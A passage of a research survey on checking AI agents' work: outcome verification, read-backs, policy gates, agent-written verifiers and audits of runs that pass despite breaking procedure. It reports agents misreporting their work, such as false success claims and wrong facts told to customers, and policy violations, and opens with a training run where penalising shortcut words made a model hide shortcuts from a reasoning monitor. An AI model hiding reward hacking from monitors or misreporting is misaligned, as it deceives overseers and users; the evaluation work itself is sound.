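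Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that yielded no production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

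The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, and that a monitor of its reasoning would therefore miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Nobody had set out to train the model to hide anything. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. At the end of the affected run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning retained some value as evidence.

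## Verifying the outcome in the environment

To verify an outcome, the harness saves a copy of the environment state before the agent starts the task. When the agent stops, a program reads the state again through its own connection, without relying on the agent's report, and compares this final state with what the task required.

Comparing the environment with a copy from before the run shows whether anything changed. Without this comparison, an agent asked to cancel a ticket that was already cancelled could get credit for doing nothing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, therefore requires evidence that the change happened during the run. It also requires protected fields to have the same values as before.

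The check of the final state has to be independent of the agent because agents often claim success falsely. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker starts when the agent tries to finish. It gets the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It has to find the file or database that the instruction refers to, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. The final state must also be saved. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of web page controls, gives no credit for a correct selection if the task requires the agent to press "Apply" or "Save" and it doesn't.

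### Four checks on the airline

The simplest check compares the final database with a complete reference state, as in τ-bench. A program can build this reference by running the correct actions on a fresh copy of the initial database, as *WRIT* (2026) does to generate training tasks. If policy forbids a requested cancellation, the reference is the original database, because there are no correct actions to run.

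AppWorld uses task-specific tests. Each test is a short program that checks chosen facts about the final state, such as whether a September booking has the status "cancelled". The rest of the state can vary, so the test accepts different ways of doing the task, but it catches an unwanted change only if its writer thought to check for it.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the state before and after a run and lists every database row that was added, deleted or changed. Its 224 tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. For each task, the benchmark specifies the type, table, field values and number of expected changes. Any other change counts as a side effect, unless it affects only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. A run with a side effect scores zero, even if it did everything the user asked. Comparing the final state with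 a whole reference database would also reject such a run, but the list of differences shows which change was unwanted.

A read-back is a smaller check that runs after each write. The harness reads the record the agent just changed and checks whether the change took effect.

| Check | A: uninsured ticket cancelled | B: nothing cancelled | C: lucky cancellation | D: wrong booking cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
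| Reference state that follows policy | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Test that the requested ticket is cancelled | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| State difference with expected changes that follow policy | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects and lists the June booking |
| Read-back after each write | Accepts | Never runs | Accepts | Accepts |

The result for variant A depends on where the expected state came from. If its author copied it from the customer's request, it lists the uninsured ticket as cancelled. Variant A then passes the check despite violating the policy, and an agent that correctly refused to cancel the ticket would fail. Variant C passes all four checks because its final state is right, and only a check on the procedure can catch the missing lookup.

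A write triggers a read-back, so none runs in variant B. In variant D, the read-back confirms that the June booking is cancelled, as the agent instructed. Asking for the September booking instead wouldn't help if the read-back used the same faulty lookup tool, because the tool would ignore the date again and return the June booking, now marked "cancelled".

### Reading back a write

Agents often don't check their own writes. *Soteria* reports that, when rules weren't enforced, Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one in 21 of 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. The most common violation was writing without checking. In one run, the agent made only two calls, one to list some experiments and one to write the best result to a file. It didn't look at the template already in the folder or read the file back afterwards.

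A tool's response may be wrong even when the agent and the tool both work correctly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) lists several ways this happens. A request can time out after the server has carried it out. A server can complete part of a change and report success. A database can take time to show a new write, so an immediate read returns the old value.

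One way to verify an outcome is to attach a postcondition to each action, which is a condition that must hold once the action is complete. For an invoice, a database row must exist with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would accept a half-written invoice. The check returns true, false or unknown. If the response to an action is unclear, the harness waits and then runs the check. It stops if the result is true, and waits and checks again if the result is unknown. It repeats the action only if the result is false, using a key that lets the server recognise a duplicate request.

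Mansoor and colleagues tested checking the environment's state before retrying, in a simulator with two tasks, using Gemini Flash-Lite and 25 runs per condition. At the highest fault rate, agents that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. Agents that checked first did so in 20% of runs on both tasks. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying raised task success from about 58% to 80%, while checking and then retrying raised it to 72%. With so few runs, the difference between 80% and 72% may be due to chance, but most of the benefit seems to come from checking the state.

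A read-back can also correct what the agent tells the user. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), postcondition checks reduced wrong closing claims by 28 percentage points over 144 matched pairs of runs. The reduction was 52 points in 27 pairs where an action had only partly succeeded but the response overstated it. The checks did not reduce wrong claims by the GPT model in the study, which already avoided them by reporting cautiously.

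### Effects outside the comparison or after it

An outcome check misses a failure if the harm is in something it doesn't compare. This seems to have happened in Mansoor and colleagues' own experiment, where one task is to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, all 25 runs with the check counted as successes, yet 20% of them contained duplicated side effects. The published postcondition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, which would explain how runs with duplicates could count as successes.

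Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications, analytics and caching because the agent can't see them and they don't affect the benchmark's tasks. For an airline, though, notifications can matter a great deal. If the agent cancels the June trip by mistake, notices, and restores it, the database looks the same as before, but the customer may have received an email saying that the trip was cancelled.

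A check that runs too early can reject a good run or accept a failed one. If a refund takes three days to appear, a check made right after the conversation will reject a good run if it requires the refund, or accept a run whose refund never arrives if it looks only at the ticket's status. An operator can avoid both errors by recording the refund as unknown and checking it again later.

### Where the required end state comes from

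A live request has no recorded answer, so a person or program has to work out the required end state from the request, the policy and the current data. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as a test oracle, and sorts them by what a tester would point to if someone challenged the verdict.

| Main source of authority | Studies | Example for the airline |
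|---|---|---|
| A written specification | 35 | The policy document |
| The current code or its tests | 17 | Whatever the cancel tool allows |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | What the model believes airlines usually allow |
| Criteria that a person supplies | 7 | A supervisor's decision on this request |
| A separate implementation | 5 | The result a second agent reaches |
| An earlier version | 2 | What the previous agent did |
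| General signs of failure, such as a crash | 0 | An error from the cancel tool |

Just over half of the studies (42) reach a verdict without any external specification. Their methods can be used where no specification exists, but they provide less to check a disputed verdict against. In the airline example, a method that treats the cancel tool's behaviour as the authority would approve variant A, because the tool allows the cancellation. A method that relies on a model's general knowledge of airlines might approve it too.

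Two checks can contain the same code but deserve different amounts of trust, depending on where their rules came from. If a programmer copied "the ticket must be insured" from the policy, anyone can look up the rule, but if a model guessed it, there is no source to look up. Mughal and Bilal also point out that "LLM judge" describes how a check reaches a verdict without specifying the basis for it, which may be the policy, the judge's own knowledge or a supervisor's criteria. Their ranking of sources is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure error rates, and the studies they reviewed test conventional software rather than agents.

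### When an agent writes the check

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write outcome checks themselves. The agent gets the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task, and writes a program that must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden test cases, which include alternative valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and attempts to fool the check.

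The 19 models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and accepting 67% of valid ones. At those rates, if 5% of an agent's runs failed, only about 13% of the runs Astra's programs rejected would be real failures. Tasks that require inspecting the environment state were the hardest, and the models' programs accepted an average of just 28% of valid solutions to them.

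In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false alarms came from a minority of checking programs that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. Testing each program on one solution known to be correct would expose the faulty ones before anyone relied on them.

Some of the programs enforced a requirement that wasn't in the task. In a simulated bank, GPT-6 Astra left a permitted tool, which only reads a customer's dispute history, off its list of those an agent could use. Its check therefore treated that lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shop, a check identified office items by keywords, but its keywords didn't match the headphones, so it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

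Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks to learn why the agents' own tests hadn't revealed the problem. For eight, the agent had tested only solutions that already met the invented requirement. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed, and the agent acknowledged that its testing was incomplete but submitted the check anyway.

Individual tests can have far lower error rates. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), where language models test software against a written specification, 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded. But a check made of many tests rejects a good result if any one of them is wrong. If each test had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a set of 50 would contain at least one wrong test about 40% of the time.

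### Reusing a check on new data

A company could write and debug one check for each type of request and reuse it, but the same instruction can require a different result when the data changes. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about a reused check: whether it works out the current requirement correctly, and whether using its verdicts leads to correct results. The benchmark has 97 tasks in the four services from Agent-Diff.

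In one task, the agent has to assign a garden plot to Rashida without changing the plot's status. DeepSeek Pro wrote programs to check the outcome when the available data showed the status as "Active", and one program hard-coded "Active" as the expected status. When the plot started out "Dormant", that program rejected runs that correctly left the status unchanged and accepted one that changed it to "Active". Another of DeepSeek Pro's programs compared the status before and after the run and judged every outcome correctly.

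Ning and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro each write two programs per task for 48 tasks. They ran every program on the original data, on data with irrelevant changes, and on data where the requirement had changed. They also replayed a solution that was right for the original data but wrong once the requirement changed. The irrelevant changes affected no verdicts.

| Programs with every verdict correct, out of 96 | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
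|---|---|---|
| On the original data | 89 | 83 |
| After the requirement changed | 83 | 81 |
| After the change, including the replayed solution | 82 | 79 |
| Written afresh for the changed data, same tests | 82 | 86 |

Most programs still worked after the change. Writing new ones produced no improvement for Flash and seven more fully correct programs for Pro. For both models, the difference in average accuracy could be due to chance.

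The second experiment let the checks affect what the agent did. Ning and colleagues saved 44 runs partway through and again at the end, then continued from all 88 points under different policies. Under one policy, a program written by DeepSeek Pro judged the result. If the program rejected the result, the agent learned only that the check had not accepted it, and could continue up to twice. If the program still rejected the result, the system withheld it. Another policy used no check and asked the agent twice to continue checking its work.

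The policy without a check delivered a correct result from 84 of the 88 points, compared with 66 with the program. The program withheld 17 results, of which 13 were correct. In one case, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program had an older team stored. The program rejected the result without explanation, so the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the wrong result.

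Correct delivery depended mostly on the quality of the program. Of the 33 programs that made no errors on labelled outcomes for the new data, 32 led to correct delivery from both saved points, compared with 1 of the 11 that made at least one error. An operator could use such a test to decide which checks to trust, but would first need correctly labelled outcomes for the new data. The experiment also used generic feedback, and agents might have responded better if told which condition they had failed.

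Programs can be faster and stricter than a judge that inspects the data afresh each time. On tasks involving collections of items, programs written by DeepSeek Flash accepted 3.5% of failed results, while the same model acting as a live judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 78% of good results, compared with 99% for the judge. A program took a median of 0.6 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the judge.

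### Verifiers for computer-use agents

An agent that works through a screen may use websites whose databases the operator can't read. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for these cases that works mainly from screenshots. A language model first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. The verifier then examines the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. A separate pass looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as a warranty added to a purchase.

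On two sets of runs with human labels, the new verifier accepted 1% and 8% of failed runs, while an older judge, WebVoyager, accepted 45% and 60% using GPT-4o. The new verifier also raised false alarms on 32% and 31% of the runs that people considered successful. Part of the difference between the two judges came from the model, since WebVoyager accepted only 10% and 28% of failed runs when it used GPT-5.2, as the new verifier does.

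*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that can operate the computer as well as review screenshots. In one example, an agent was supposed to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The screenshots didn't show whether it had, so the verifier ran its own commands and found that the task had failed.

Two systems from October 2026, both called VeriCUA, also gather evidence this way. In one, *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026), a judge lists what success requires and marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model then investigates the unresolved requirements in the live environment.

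*VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration* (2026) inspects the application before writing its checks and gives no verdict if the evidence is inconclusive. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a judge that reads images and 16.9% for automatically generated checks. It reached a verdict on 82% of runs, and 95% of those verdicts were correct. Someone would still have to review the remaining 18% or treat them as failures.

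### When the outcome check is a test suite

For a coding agent, the environment state is the code it leaves behind, and the usual outcome check is a set of tests. These are a partial oracle because they run the program on chosen inputs and check chosen results. They can miss a failure like variant A if they cover what the user asked for but not the rules the code must also follow.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent frameworks, including MetaGPT, OpenHands and Aider, 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing known vulnerabilities. They obtained 1,030 valid runs and looked for security flaws in the results that parsed correctly and passed the available functional checks. A static analyser, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, and a risk score based on similar patterns flagged 252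 of these results. Manual review confirmed 170 of the flagged results as silent failures.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection. In 36, it added one that was incomplete or easy to bypass, and in 52, it introduced a new vulnerability. One agent had to repair code that built a shell command from user input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

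The 170 cases are 16.5% of all valid runs, but this is not an estimate of how often test-passing code is vulnerable, because the total includes runs that failed the functional checks and Bai and colleagues chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures. They also didn't review code that neither tool had flagged, so they may have missed vulnerabilities. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

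The multi-agent frameworks usually had a language model review the code, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the vulnerability. Often the plan had already left out the security requirement, and the reviewer checked the code only against the plan, so it had no basis for noticing the omission. A check that copies its expected state from the customer's request would likewise miss any requirement the request left out.

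Security is also only one reason to reject code that passes its tests. Maintainers might turn down a patch because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or changes more than the issue called for. Bai and colleagues' figures don't cover those cases.

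## Checking actions and procedures against policy

An outcome check runs after the agent has changed something and accepts any run that ends in the right state, including the lucky cancellation in variant C. A policy check examines the agent's actions instead. The harness can run a policy check before a tool call to stop a forbidden action, or later on the stored transcript to find runs that reached the right result in the wrong way.

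### A gate on the cancel tool

A gate sits between the agent and a policy-permissive tool, such as the cancel tool in variant A, which executes any well-formed call. Reddy and colleagues define it as a function:

*g*(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

The function doesn't call a language model or write anything. If it returns "reject", the harness skips the tool call and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else. For the simplified insurance rule, the gate needs one line:

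*g*(cancel, *b*, *s*) = allow if *s*[*b*].insurance = "yes", otherwise reject

Here *b* is the booking number and *s* is the database. In variant A, the insurance field is "no", so the gate rejects the cancellation whatever the customer claimed. In variant C, the field is "yes", so the gate allows the call and nobody learns that the agent skipped the lookup.

Another gate can reject any write to a record that the agent hasn't read earlier in the conversation. It would stop both cancellations until the agent looked up the booking. The state this gate checks has to include the agent's earlier calls as well as the database. Neither gate catches the other two variants. Variant B has no cancel call to check, and in variant D the agent has read the June booking, which is insured.

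Gates work only for rules that a program can check from the call and the recorded state. The programmer has to choose what happens when a fact is missing. The gate above rejects a booking with a blank insurance field, whereas one that rejects only when the field is "no" would let it through. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles policy documents into gates, favouring the stricter form for rules about confirmation and authorisation. The programmer also has to choose what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues' harness allows the call, so a crash can cause a missed failure but not a false alarm.

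### Four gates in the benchmark airline

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench. The gates enforce the conditions for cancelling, check baggage fees, block changes to the number of passengers, and require a lookup before a write. The main agent was GPT-4o mini. In 78% of its observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

| Test | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points |
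|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs per condition | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 |
| Replication, 750 runs per condition | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 |
| First test, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 |
| First test, 24 tasks where no gate fired | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs per condition | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 |

The gates also made GPT-4o mini more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

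Gates fired on 52% of the tasks. Scores rose by 19.2 points on those tasks and 5.0 points on the rest, for a weighted average of 12.4. The 5.0-point gain is probably chance, since the gates did nothing on those tasks and the 95% interval runs from −5.0 to 14.2. The 10 points contributed by tasks where gates fired are therefore a better estimate of the gates' overall effect than the full 12.4.

Reddy and colleagues then audited these gates and a fifth candidate, which covers basic economy tickets. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference run does not include the rejected call.

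| Gate | Calls rejected | Precision | Change in success without it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation conditions | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Lookup before a write | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage fees | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Removing the cancellation gate was the only removal that lowered success, though all the changes in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 rejections. A deterministic gate with a badly written rule makes the same mistake every time, so someone has to audit each gate separately.

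The 78% for the lookup gate may be too low. If the gate blocked the cancellation in variant C, the audit would count that as a false alarm, because the reference run also cancels the ticket. But blocking it would be correct if the ground truth included the procedure.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that policy forbids. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while those without them succeeded in at most 1 of 16. But agents don't always recover from a rejection. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which failed all five attempts.

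Two negative controls support the explanation that gates help because the airline's tools are permissive. Retail tools already enforce many of their own rules, and adding gates on eight retail tasks lowered success from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of that drop to a gate bug that blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, their gate never fired in 200 tasks, and success stayed about the same.

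The evidence that the gates help GPT-5.2, the stronger model, is weaker. It still attempted forbidden writes, since the gates fired in 43 of its 250 runs. But the interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the result was not replicated. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on one set of tasks, with none held out. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates return, which hint at what the agent should do next.

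### Successful runs that broke the procedure

An agent can break some rules without changing the final state. In *CXBench*, a 2026 benchmark of regulated customer service, the outcome check can confirm that a bank's agent filed the right dispute, but not that it made the required disclosures first. *CXBench* therefore grades the process separately.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, did the same for τ-bench. They ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task. A run that passed the benchmark's outcome check then had to pass six more checks:

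- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- What the agent tells the customer about the policy is accurate.
- The actions it claims to have taken match its tool calls.
- The prices, dates and other data it reports match what the tools returned.
- The agent respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each check gives 0 or 1, and Cao and colleagues multiply the results. A single fault therefore turns a success into a failure.

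| Agent | Retail success | Retail, all six checks | Airline success | Airline, all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the agent and domain. In retail, Mistral did better than Kimi on the original measure but worse on the stricter one.

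In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it transferred the case to a human. The run passed because the agent had made the expected lookup and left the database unchanged. A human who trusted that description might have paid compensation the customer wasn't due. In another run, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m.

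### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 judged all six checks, including those on its own runs. Advani found that judges often fail to separate false successes from true ones, but Cao and colleagues gave their judge an easier task. The judge had the policy, information about the correct result and the full transcript, and the corrupt-success count includes only runs that had already passed the outcome check. The judge therefore mainly had to compare particular statements and actions with the evidence it was given.

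Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had marked as corrupt and agreed with the judge on 124. If only those count, 25% of GPT-5's airline successes were corrupt, along with 35% of Kimi's and 75% of Mistral's. Some errors came from the simulator. In several runs, for example, the simulated customer agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out.

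The manual reviews covered only errors that the judge had reported, so they don't show how many it missed. Mohammadi's step-checking judge rarely caught invented promises, which suggests that many of the misses could be in what agents tell customers. In that case the true share of corrupt successes would be higher.

A judge can also be wrong about actions. Yu and colleagues took 160 write calls from airline and retail runs and compared the verdicts of a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of a program containing hand-written rules. The two disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the transcript shows that the judge was wrong. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside the 24-hour cancellation window. In another 43, the judge and the program interpreted a rule differently, in 3 the program had missed a violation, and 1 remained unresolved. The sample deliberately included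 many suspected violations, so the rate of disagreement doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

### Lookups that never happened

Rabinovich and colleagues asked only whether the agent had obtained the facts that the policy depends on before it changed anything. They started with ToolGuard, which uses a language model to turn a policy document into Python guard functions, one for each tool that can change the state.

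For each write in a transcript, their program runs the matching guard with the same arguments. Whenever the guard looks something up, the program searches the part of the transcript before the write for the same lookup or another that returned the same information. A customer's statement doesn't count as a lookup. If the search finds nothing and the run still ended in the right state, the run is a near miss. In variant C, the guard reads the booking to check its insurance, but the transcript contains no lookup of that booking.

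Equivalent lookups are easy to overlook. For instance, an agent that has searched for available flights doesn't need a separate call to check that its chosen flight is available. To test the search for near misses, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly and gave a near-miss rate of 7% for both agents. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but most of its detections were false alarms, and it gave rates of 17% and 20%.

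Using Claude's code, Rabinovich and colleagues measured six agents on a corrected version of the airline benchmark, with 200 runs per agent. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs. The paper's headline range of 8% to 17% is the share among runs with at least one write, including runs that failed. As a share of each agent's successful runs, near misses were roughly 7% to 16%.

Agents skipped the flight-status lookup more often than any other step, though policy requires it before they move a customer to a new flight. The original benchmark had no tool for this lookup, so the researchers added one. Skipping it might put a customer on an unavailable flight but, unlike skipping the insurance check, doesn't let a dishonest customer get around the rules.

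### Why the rates differ

Several other studies have counted procedure violations in runs that passed an outcome check. Yu and colleagues checked the successful runs of an agent based on Gemma 4 26B against hand-written airline rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) applied the same rules to runs collected for training agents. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports on telecom agents guided by a verifier, and two of its authors independently worked out which steps the policy requires and in what order.

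*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and includes newer models. Of the 254 runs that reached the right outcome but broke a rule, 164 lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those runs.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, looked for anomalies without a company policy to check against. They collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw agents on BFCL tasks, using six models. Their five types of anomaly are:

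- taking on more than the agent's capabilities allow, despite signs of the gap
- writing while an important ambiguity remains unresolved
- committing to something on weak evidence
- writing to an external file or service before checking enough
- ignoring errors and moving on to riskier actions

| Study | Domain | What counts as a violation | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Airline and retail | A fault on any of the six checks | 27–78% |
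| Cao and colleagues | Airline | An action that breaks policy | 11–29% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Airline | A write without a necessary lookup | 7–16% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | A write that breaks one of 16 rules | 17% |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail | A write that breaks one of 11 rules | 22% |
| Yu | Airline, runs without a gate | A write that breaks one of the same 16 rules | 5% |
| *PolicyGuide* | Telecom | A missing or misplaced step | 37% |
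| *BABA-Bench* | Patient advocacy | Missing permission or evidence, or a prohibited action | 28% |
| Liu and colleagues | Function calling | One of five anomalies | 9% |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Cao and colleagues count anything false or incomplete that the agent tells the customer about the policy, as well as actions that break it. For example, they faulted Kimi for leaving out an exception for cabin upgrades when it said that basic economy tickets can't be modified. Their published cases give rates of 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral when only actions that break policy are included, which are much closer to the rates in the other airline studies.

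The number of violations found can also depend on how a single rule is read. The airline and retail policies require the customer's confirmation before a write, and Yu and colleagues normally require a new "yes" for each write. If one "yes" can cover several writes that the agent announced together, the number of successful runs with a violation falls from 17 to about 9 of 98 for airline and from 52 to about 24 of 239 for retail.

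Even under the same rules, the violation rate varies with the agent and the tasks, which is why the airline has rates of both 17% and 5%. In *BABA-Bench*, the share of outcome-complete runs that broke a rule rose from 11% in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest. Yu attributes the airline's low rates partly to forbidden writes, which usually leave the database in the wrong state, so the run fails and isn't counted. A missing disclosure or consent may leave the outcome unchanged, so the run can still be counted.

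The 9% figure from *OpenClawBench* is less certain than its sample size suggests. A language model produced the labels. They matched human labels on 280 of 300 runs, but labeling every run normal would have matched on 275, because only 25 were anomalous. The two human annotators agreed on 278 runs, a κ of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The outcome check accepted 99.6% of all runs, so either the tasks were easy or the check was lenient.

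Models that weren't trained on the labels flagged far too many runs. GPT-5.4 caught 81% of the anomalies, but it flagged 42% of the test runs when only 15% were labeled anomalous, and its precision was 29%. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that Liu and colleagues trained on their labels also caught 81%, with 66% precision. Clearer instructions that included a guide to the anomaly types raised GPT-5.4's F1 score against the human labels from 0.29 to 0.56.

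### Checking only the steps that change state

Reviewing every step takes time, so in *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which steps matter most. In their τ-bench runs, only 14% to 18% of steps changed the environment. They counted how many more or fewer writes and lookups each run had than the reference run, and used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success.

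For GPT-5 in the airline domain, each extra or missing write multiplied the odds of success by 0.13, which would reduce an 80% chance of success to about 34%. Each extra or missing lookup multiplied the odds by 0.96, which would reduce the same 80% chance to about 79%. Across three models and both domains, a difference in writes cut the odds by 55% to 96%, and a difference in lookups cut them by 1% to 19%.

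This result partly reflects how the benchmark grades runs, since only writes can change the final database. The regression therefore can't show how much a near miss matters. It does show that checking writes can prevent most failed outcomes, and gates check writes for the same reason.

Before each action that changes data, SABER has a second model describe the action in plain language and ask the customer to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes less relevant parts of the conversation. On the corrected airline tasks, success rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. In a separate test with Qwen3, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points, and together they added about 20. Gains were smaller on the retail tasks, where Claude's score fell slightly.

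Asking the customer to confirm can catch a misunderstanding, such as the wrong trip in variant D if the description includes the date. It can't stop variant A, because the customer who lied about the insurance wants the cancellation and will confirm it.

Cuadron and colleagues had to correct the benchmark's tasks because some reference answers broke its policy. One sent a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation. Another exchanged a product for an identical one. Such errors limited airline scores to roughly 70%. They also affect any audit that treats the reference run as proof that a gate was right or wrong.

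### Turning a policy document into rules

Writing gates by hand takes work, so several systems provide languages for writing them or generate the rules from text. In AgentSpec, which Yu and colleagues review, each rule names the event that triggers it, the condition to check and what to do if it holds. Other systems they review translate policies into Datalog or Cedar, two languages for formal rules, or use a logic solver to check each call.

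A rule may depend on the order of several tool calls. *Sapien* (2026) extends regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, to describe permitted sequences of these calls. Its variables carry values from one call to the next, so a rule could require the agent to look up a booking before cancelling that same booking.

Other rules require an action instead of forbidding one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of an in-car assistant that must close any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The compiled rule specifies the threshold, the required action and the tool that reads the window positions. With the windows 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, it produces two obligations, one for the driver's window and one for the front passenger's. A gate that only blocks forbidden calls would miss an agent that left the windows open.

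Translating a written policy into formal rules can introduce errors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems usually leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result. Ideally, the rules and the written policy would agree on every decision in every state the system can reach, but nobody has a reliable way to check this.

The language model in Yu and colleagues' compiler generated 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail. Simple checks against the tools' definitions found structural defects in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the agent had authenticated the customer. After rules were repaired or rejected and duplicates were merged, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

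A rule can pass those checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request, but the compiled rule blocked requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule over old transcripts, where it would have rejected 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. An operator with stored transcripts can run the same test before enforcing a rule on real customers.

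The compiled gates cut the share of the Gemma agent's writes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate hand-written rules, because the gates' own rules would not reveal violations the gates had missed. The airline agent also made only a third as many writes, mainly because the gates refused 226 attempts. Its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, while retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, and both differences could be due to chance. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two rules that the compiler had left out.

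Yu found that compiled gates can also reject actions the user asked for. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, the gates marked 71 successful training runs as violations. In 26 of those runs, the forbidden call was the one the user had requested. According to Yu, a checker applies its predicates exactly, but those predicates may not capture what the policy's author meant.

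### What a predicate cannot decide

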